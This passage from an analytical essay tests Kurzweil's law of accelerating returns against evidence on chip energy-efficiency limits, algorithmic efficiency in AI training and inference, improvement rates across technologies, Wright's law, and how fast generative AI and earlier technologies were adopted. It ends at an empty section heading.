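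Nvidia's best chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since the H100 of 2022, because Nvidia gave more of the chip to circuits for AI. Physical limits didn't force this decline, since AMD's best GPU of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at the same arithmetic.

In January 2026, Hennessy judged that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over, with "easy gains largely harvested". He called for new algorithms, models and architectures as well as better manufacturing.

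His own slides contain a possible counterexample. The 16-bit speed of Google's TPUs rose tenfold from the second generation to the larger version of the fifth, then another fivefold by the seventh. But the seventh generation was the first to combine several pieces of silicon in one package, so part of the jump came from using more silicon, as with the B200.

### The chip designers' case

Chip designers at Nvidia are more optimistic. In *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a company article, Dally was confident that Nvidia's progress would continue despite smaller gains from manufacturing. His 2024 slides forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. But a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, which would last until about 2028 at one doubling a year.

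Nvidia already has a test chip that supports part of this forecast. It performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs are zeros, about ten times the H100's efficiency at 8 bits. But the circuit measures only 0.15 square millimetres, and it reaches this efficiency at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz. Running full-sized chips this way would save electricity but require many more chips for the same work.

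Packaging lets designers build a GPU larger than the largest piece of silicon a factory can print. The B200 joins two such pieces with a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second, so programs can treat them as one GPU. The combined GPU is faster, but buyers pay for twice the silicon. Splitting a design into smaller pieces can save money because a defect ruins less of the chip, but that saving is limited.

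Stacking could help more, because it shortens the distance data travels. AI chips already use stacked memory, and by Dally's figures a read from memory beside the arithmetic circuits uses 5 picojoules, compared with 640 for a read from a separate chip. Stacking the arithmetic circuits themselves is harder. Two layers give off twice as much heat in the same area, so a commenter on the forum post expected most transistors in a many-layered chip to stay switched off. Hennessy also lists cooling as an obstacle, along with making dense connections between layers and the number of working chips a factory would get.

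Optical links, which send data between chips as light, would mainly improve large systems. LightCounting's *Optics grab attention at Hot Chips 2023* (2023) reports that they featured in several talks at the conference. Faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, so programs can get closer to the theoretical speed their hardware already has, but they don't make the multiplications themselves more efficient.

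The most ambitious proposals replace the transistor circuits. Nearly all chips use a design called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for a CMOS operation at about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) and argues that going lower will require new devices and materials. That minimum can't apply to every number format, however, because Nvidia's test chip uses ordinary CMOS and needs only about 10 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation.

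*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) proposes new devices that would use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. The test chip already falls within that range, so these devices would have to beat improved CMOS as well as today's products. According to the article, brain-inspired chips built from ordinary digital circuits still have the same device limits.

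The human brain gives some reason to expect better devices. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current digital hardware. Much of that range arises because such comparisons depend on what counts as one operation in a brain.

### Landauer's bound

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without using any record of what it held. The reset reduces the cell's possible states from two to one. Its entropy, which measures the number of possible states, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

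Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat of

E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. At that limit, one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. That gap equals about 28 doublings in efficiency, but conventional chips cannot achieve most of them because each operation involves far more than erasing one bit.

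### How far conventional chips can go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a more practical limit. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy per transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch charges one wire. C is the wire capacitance per unit of length, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

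A transistor can't work reliably at Landauer's bound, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times the bound. (They give the bound itself as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules because they left out the factor ln 2, but the error is small compared with this range.) They estimated that a 4-bit multiplication takes at least 30 switches, and up to 3,000 in a chip with more control circuits. For the wires, they assumed voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, and that capacitance per unit of length, which has barely changed since 2007, could fall at most tenfold.

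They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, they assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That left room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100, or 7.7 doublings.

The uncertainty is large. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a range of 5.4 to 10 doublings. How long they last depends on the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the 32-bit efficiency of GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 1.57 years for the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's best chips, a rate that includes the one-time gains from 16-bit and matrix circuits. Counting from 2023, conventional chips would reach the limit in these years:

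| Doublings remaining in 2023 | One every 1.57 years | One every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 2031 | 2037 |
| 7.7 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 10 | 2039 | 2050 |

The slower rate seems more likely, since the one-time gains can't recur. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* provides some recent evidence for it, reporting that Nvidia's Rubin generation doesn't clearly beat Blackwell in operations per joule, because each chip's power rose from about 1 kilowatt to around 2. Faster efficiency gains would also use up the remaining room for progress in conventional chips sooner.

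Energy efficiency also limits computing per dollar. Ho and colleagues compared the $30,000 price of an H100 with the cost of the electricity it would use in five years, about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip became free and its efficiency stayed the same, the cost of computing would fall only elevenfold. If efficiency also rose 207-fold and the price of electricity didn't change, computing per dollar would rise about 2,300-fold in total, or eleven doublings.

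Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 goes far beyond that: by his formula, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If each calculation were a 4-bit operation at the central estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips, the machine would draw about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Even if each calculation used only Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, the machine would draw about 290 kilowatts.

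### Reversible computing and Lloyd's bound

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer discards information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough extra bits to recover its inputs, and in principle it can use less energy than the bound. After a calculation, a reversible computer copies the answer and then runs backwards, which returns the extra bits to their starting values without erasing them.

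In reversible computing, running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and storing the extra bits takes memory. The circuits also have to charge and discharge their wires slowly, because a slower current wastes less energy. Halving the speed roughly halves the loss per operation, but a buyer needs twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. At the H100's 2023 price, the buyer would spend another $30,000 on hardware to save about $1,500 of electricity. Reversible computing would become attractive only if chips became much cheaper relative to power. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their estimate because it would require a major redesign of today's circuits.

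Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, uses a result called the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits the number of operations per second to 2E/πħ. E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter contains mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the most it could perform is

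2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd's earlier paper, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls such a machine the "ultimate laptop". It would hold about 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre. Nobody is likely to build one, because all of its mass would have to be used as energy in the calculation, at a temperature of about a billion degrees.

The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. If it weighed a kilogram, it would be about 119 doublings below Lloyd's bound. At one doubling every two years, chips would reach the bound in about 2260. Under Kurzweil's double exponential, $1,000 would buy computing at the level of Lloyd's bound in about 2090.

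## Algorithmic efficiency

Computing can keep progressing after improvements in chips slow down if programmers find ways to get the same results with fewer operations. Halving the number of operations helps a user as much as doubling the chip's speed. Kurzweil's charts omit this progress because they measure only calculations per second. By most estimates, algorithms for AI have improved faster than hardware.

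### Effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a result, such as a test score, and tracking how much computation is needed to reach it. If the best method needed 900 trillion operations last year and needs 300 trillion now, efficiency has tripled.

Effective compute combines this gain with growth in hardware use. Suppose a lab trains an AI model with 10²⁴ operations, and a year later trains another with four times as many, using a method that is three times as efficient. The old method would have needed 3 × 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, to produce a model as good as the second, so effective compute has grown 12-fold in a year. Both growth rates are close to published estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a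 year, and a well-known estimate for efficiency is about threefold.

At that rate, effective compute doubles about every 3.3 months, compared with 6 months for physical compute alone. The growth of effective compute accelerates only if physical compute or algorithmic efficiency starts to grow at a faster rate.

### Algorithms outside AI

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president claimed that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out that the claim rested on a single example, programs that solve systems of linear equations. They went through 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers, and grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into 113 families. They then compared improvement in 110 of these families with Hennessy and Patterson's record of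 processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

The result depends on the size of the problem:

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

The speedup from a better algorithm can grow with the amount of data. Ignoring constant factors, a simple sorting method called bubble sort takes about n² steps to sort n items, while merge sort takes about n × log₂ n. Merge sort is therefore about 100 times as fast for a thousand items, 50,000 times as fast for a million and 33 million times as fast for a billion.

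Just under half of the algorithm families hardly improved, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Constant factors can cancel such gains in practice, though Sherry and Thompson found that they usually don't. Matrix multiplication, which AI relies on heavily, is an exception. To their knowledge, nobody has implemented the theoretically fastest methods for it, because the constants are so large.

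Algorithms also improve in jumps. In 1971, Donald Knuth cut the time needed to build an optimal search tree from exponential to cubic, and in the same year two other researchers cut it to n log n. Half a century later, Sherry and Thompson could find no better exact method. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, and a smaller share in each later decade. Some algorithms had already reached their theoretical optimum, and the remaining improvements may have been harder to find.

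That slowdown is evidence against accelerating returns in classical computer science, but it is only weak evidence about AI. Sherry and Thompson counted only exact methods, which guarantee the right answer. Neural networks give approximate answers, and the growing interest in approximate methods may have drawn researchers away from exact ones.

### The first estimates for AI

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition programs and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this as efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year.

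Epoch AI objects that the apparent contribution of better algorithms depends on the chosen target. Better algorithms seem to matter little for an easy target, which early programs can reach with a little more computation, but seem to explain almost all the progress towards a hard one, which early programs might never reach with any realistic amount.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting a formula to 230 models. They started from a known relationship between a model's error at predicting text, L, its number of weights, N, and the amount of text it learned from, D:

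L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper then lets each weight and each word count for more in later years, with both effects growing exponentially. The fitted growth rates imply that the computation needed to reach a given error fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months.

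Like the straight lines fitted to GPU data, this formula can't show acceleration. But the researchers looked for a change after 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared, and they saw no clear fall in the rate.

The estimate is also less certain than the precise doubling time suggests, because later models had both better algorithms and more computation, and the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold.

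### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

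Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of nearly 300 to explain.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. In their experiments, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of error and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023:

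| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total is about 2.1-fold a year, and the first two rows account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The factors are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and better tuning might have helped the LSTM. But even with the measured difference between the two designs raised or lowered by 25%, these two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

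If that is right, growth in efficiency partly reflects growth in hardware use. Suppose a new design's advantage over an old one doubles whenever the training budget rises tenfold. A developer who increases the budget tenfold will then record a doubling of algorithmic efficiency without changing the algorithm. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues show that this can distort a trend. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern transformers rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against a simpler transformer.

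This undermines the 12-fold example, which treats the two rates as independent. If training budgets stopped growing, part of the threefold gain in efficiency would stop too. Small developers would also have gained much less from algorithms than large ones. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement over the decade may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

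Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical public model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

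These experiments may understate progress at large companies, because they used at most 10¹⁹ operations and missed gains that appear only at larger scales. They may also overstate it, because small models benefit more from carefully filtered text. Most of the data gains came from selecting better parts of the same archive of web pages. Such gains can't continue indefinitely, though new or artificially generated text might extend them.

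### Estimates from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Most become too easy within a few years, so tracking progress for longer requires combining several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict the scores. This places models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

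To separate algorithms from computation, they assumed

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because models in the same family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

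The plausible range for the yearly gain is 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because k is uncertain. Two of the Llama families imply gains of 4-fold and 5-fold a year, but the third implies 20-fold. If k is low, meaning that extra computation adds little capability, almost all progress is attributed to algorithms. Twelve models from one company are a weak basis for choosing k.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median line implies a 16-fold gain a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement gives about 60-fold. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold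 in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

A commenter on the full post argued that the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also do more reasoning before they answer, which may let them use less computation in training and more during use. The author regarded the training method that makes this possible as algorithmic progress. That is reasonable, but an estimate based only on training compute leaves out the additional computation during use.

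### Catching up with the frontier

MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an old result with less compute. This can be much faster than improvement in the methods used to build the most capable models.

The first developer to reach a new level usually wants the best possible model and has little reason to minimise computation. Others then know that the result is possible, and can copy published methods and remove waste. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and another uses its answers to train an equally good one with 10²³. Comparing their training computation would show a hundredfold gain in efficiency, but the second model depended on the first, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy.

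Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate for this reason. MIRI's 16-fold to 60-fold range therefore can't replace the threefold rate in the effective-compute example. That range is more relevant to how soon a company with a small budget could match today's best model.

### The price of a fixed capability

Users of a trained model pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But models that reason at length use more tokens. If the price per token halves and a task uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

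In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They compared models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On a software test, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but with only 13 data points, the interval included a price increase.

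Part of the decline came from cheaper hardware and from competition that reduced profit margins. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so that sellers can't add much to their costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware costs. Their figures give this breakdown:

| Factor per year | Science questions | Mathematics |
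|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware factor assumes that costs fell 30% a year, but the cited source, "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", implies a factor of 1.3. Epoch AI's newer series for chips sold implies about 1.5. With either correction, algorithms contribute a factor of between 3.1 and 3.6, so the threefold estimate doesn't depend much on the hardware data.

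The estimated rate of price decline depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the cost of answering the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the uncertainty interval included a rise in cost. The rate also varied with the score, from 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions to only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI found the same problem with the AlexNet target.

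The threefold result may not confirm the similar estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two numbers measure different things, and attributes most of the gain in running costs to distillation, which produces smaller models that need fewer operations per token.

Although old results became cheaper to achieve, the cost of running the top-scoring model on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because those models were larger or reasoned for longer. With cost held constant, progress on the science questions was only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on mathematics and software, so higher spending explains some, but not most, of the recent gains.

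*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a price index for the whole market by combining 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year, while the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). As with Intel's processors, the improvement came mostly from new products rather than price cuts on old ones.

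A 40% fall makes tokens only about 1.7 times as cheap each year, far less than the fivefold to tenfold gains in *The Price of Progress*. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while that paper covers only the best-value ones. But even the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability became only about 2.3 times as cheap per year in Zhu's data, so the later period it covers may also explain part of the difference.

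Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task fell, and withdrew a result claimed in an earlier version of the paper. The three series in the new version differ on whether the price rose or fell, and the margin of error for each includes zero change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

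According to Zhu, Epoch AI researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token limits, had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI repeated that figure in September 2026. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs, too few to test the figure.

### Whether the rate has risen

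The estimates for training efficiency seem to accelerate when arranged roughly by date:

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 18 months |
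| Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

But the rows measure different things. The older estimates for language models cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict general text. The last two also cover later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason. MIRI's figure also includes catch-up. Patel and Han, who applied one method to every year from 2019 to 2025, found one of the slowest rates in the table. Their results were also uneven, with one newer dataset performing much worse than the oldest, probably because it contained many legal, medical and technical documents that didn't help with the tests.

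There is better evidence that capability has accelerated. On the combined scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But their method isn't very reliable at detecting such changes. On artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from April 2026 that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Neither result shows that efficiency accelerated, since capability also rises when companies spend more on training or let models reason for longer.

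Prices show no clear sign of acceleration. In Zhu's index, the price per token at constant capability fell in steps as new models appeared, and two months in 2025 accounted for half of the total decline. The price didn't fall between January and July 2026. Both periods are too short to establish a trend.

The record for language models from 2012 to 2023 covers enough years, but it probably contains too few large advances to show whether they are arriving faster. If Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are right, most of the gain came from two innovations, whose value then grew with training budgets. Two innovations give only one interval, so there is no second interval to compare it with.

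## Adoption and economy-wide productivity

The trends discussed so far all concern computing, but Kurzweil's law is about technology in general. Progress in computing supports the law only if computing is typical, but most technologies improve far more slowly.

### Improvement rates across technologies

Engineers have good long-run performance data for only a few dozen technologies. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate how fast the others improve. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains, each a set of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Then they measured how central each domain's patents are in the patent citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations linking earlier inventions to later ones pass through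 it.

Among 30 technologies with known improvement rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula to those 30 and applied it to every domain. Their estimates include these:

| Domain | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Managing computer networks | 228.8% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Average of all domains | 19.2% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
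| Batteries and fuel cells (non-aqueous) | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Mechanical hair and wrinkle removal | 1.9% |

A few very fast domains pull the average up. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes at least five and a half years to double. The paper estimates that integrated chips improve by 36.5% a year. Only 201 domains improve faster, and more than half of them are in computing and communications. Kurzweil took his main evidence from computing, one of the fastest-improving areas of technology.

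The highest rates are for software, and they are the least certain because researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The method also assumes that each domain improves at a constant rate, so it can't detect acceleration. Singh and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies of measured technologies, which found random variation around a steady exponential trend. That seems to conflict with the superexponential growth Nagy and colleagues found in information technology, but most of their series went back to the nineteenth century, and acceleration can be hard to see in shorter records.

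In Kurzweil's model, more resources bring faster progress. Across these domains, the number of patents, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. This is weak evidence against him, since comparing drugs with software doesn't show what would happen if either got more money.

### Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used costs instead of patents. They collected 62 series, including beer, aluminium, memory chips and solar panels, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later costs.

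One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

y = Be^(−mt)

Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production:

y = Bx^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit, t is time, x is the total number of units ever made, and B, m and w are constants. Under Wright's law, y falls by the same percentage every time x doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by making things.

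Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology had itself grown roughly exponentially. If x = Ae^(gt), Wright's formula becomes

y = BA^(−w)e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's formula with m = wg. The measured values of w, m and g fitted this relationship well.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions once production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every three years. The cost then halves about every nine years. If the market matures and the doubling time rises to six years, Wright's law predicts that the cost will take over 18 years to halve, while Moore's law predicts that it would still halve about every nine years. For progress to keep accelerating under Wright's law, cumulative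 production has to grow at an ever higher percentage rate. Tuomi observed that the chip industry needed a series of new markets to keep growing. If Wright's law holds, that dependence would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating the industry's progress.

Nagy and colleagues found that forecasting errors grow fairly predictably over time. Their fitted error model implies that a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. They also concluded that information technology follows the same pattern of improvement as other technologies. Its cost fell roughly exponentially, as the cost of beer did, but much faster.

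### How quickly people adopt new technologies

Technologies that improve at steady rates could still change society faster and faster if people took them up sooner. Kurzweil's 2005 book charts how long each of several inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population:

| Technology | Kurzweil's start date | Years to reach a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 |
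| Radio | 1897 | 31 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 |

*The Economist* redrew the chart in 2014, and *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) presented it as showing an "ever-accelerating rate of technology adoption".

Taken at face value, the adoption time shrinks throughout, but much more slowly than Kurzweil's law requires. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade, and he has used the adoption data to illustrate this. From electricity to the Web, the adoption time halved about once every 43 years. Even from television to the Web, it halved only once every 34 years.

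The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found a similar trend with far more data in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They used the shape of each country's adoption curve to estimate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in that country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. This trend ran through the whole period, starting long before computers, so computers can't be the main cause.

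Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first used a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they used it. For example, a country with a few thousand tractors has adopted the tractor, even if most of its farmers still plough without one.

Some technologies don't fit the trend. Writing for Your Life's *Technological acceleration* points out that high-definition television took about ten years to go from niche to mainstream, the same as colour television four decades earlier. Both needed broadcasters and viewers to replace expensive equipment, and faster chips did little to speed that up.

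### Where the clock starts

Adoption times depend on the start and end points chosen. Kurzweil's chart puts the telephone's adoption time at 35 years, but he has also said in a talk that it took half a century to reach a quarter of Americans. McGraw Hill's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013) says the telephone took almost 45 years to reach half the population after going on sale in 1878, which would be the early 1920s. Another common figure, also 45 years, is the time it took to spread from 5% of US households around 1900 to 50% in the mid-1940s.

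The internet took nine years to reach half of US households, counting from the public Web in 1991, or about 31 years counting from ARPANET, the research network that became the internet. Smartphones took about twenty years to reach half of US adults, counting from IBM's Simon, a touchscreen phone from the early 1990s that few people bought, or six years counting from the iPhone of 2007.

Counting adoption time from mass-market launch is reasonable for measuring how fast consumers respond, but it leaves out the years engineers spent making the product good enough to sell. A test of how fast technology changes should include those years. Kurzweil's chart uses inconsistent starting points, since it dates the telephone from Bell's patent and the personal computer from a hobbyist kit.

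Comparisons of adoption speed also depend on the threshold used. Mobile phones took about 11 years to reach 10% of Americans, compared with about four for the Web, but only about seven years to go from 5% to 50%. It also matters whether the figures count households or individuals, because one telephone could serve a family of five, and whether they count owners or users. Chatbot users include people who ask one question a month, whereas anyone who owned a telephone in 1920 had paid for a line.

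According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the telephone spread slowly because companies had to build a huge physical network, the last stretch of wire to each home was the hardest part, and a telephone was of little use until other people had one. It reached 80% of US households only in the 1960s. A web service does not face these obstacles, because its users have already bought phones and connections. Comparing how fast the two spread therefore mostly measures how much infrastructure was in place at launch.

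### First use and heavy use of generative AI

To make a fairer comparison, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed working-age Americans about AI using the same kind of questions that older government surveys used for computers. They reported the results in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and later updates. By August 2025, just under three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, up from 45% a year earlier. About 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. In 2011, four years after the iPhone's launch, 35% of US adults owned a smartphone. About nine in ten now own one, and slightly more use the internet.

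Generative AI has spread faster than the computer or the internet did. But the personal computer of 1981 cost more than $1,500, while ChatGPT had a free version from its first day.

OpenAI's own counts rose just as quickly. It reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The doublings took roughly 10, 6 and 7.5 months, with no clear trend. They can't continue for long, since three more would bring the number close to 80% of the world's population.

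Firms report less AI use than individuals do. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. The share jumped to about 18% in late 2025, mostly because the Bureau changed its question to cover AI use in any business function.

Productivity depends on how much people use a technology once they have it. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers used generative AI for only 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025. A 2026 investment commentary from Zacks, which cites data from the Federal Reserve's FRED database, reports that this share had reached up to 15% in a few knowledge-intensive industries by the second quarter of 2026. Across all employed adults, the average time saved rose from about 1.4% to about 2.1% of working hours over roughly a year and a half. If workers had spent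 all of that extra time producing more, output per hour would have risen by about 0.7%. That would be a respectable contribution, but workers estimated the savings themselves, and some presumably used the time to finish work earlier rather than produce more.

### Productivity before and after 2005

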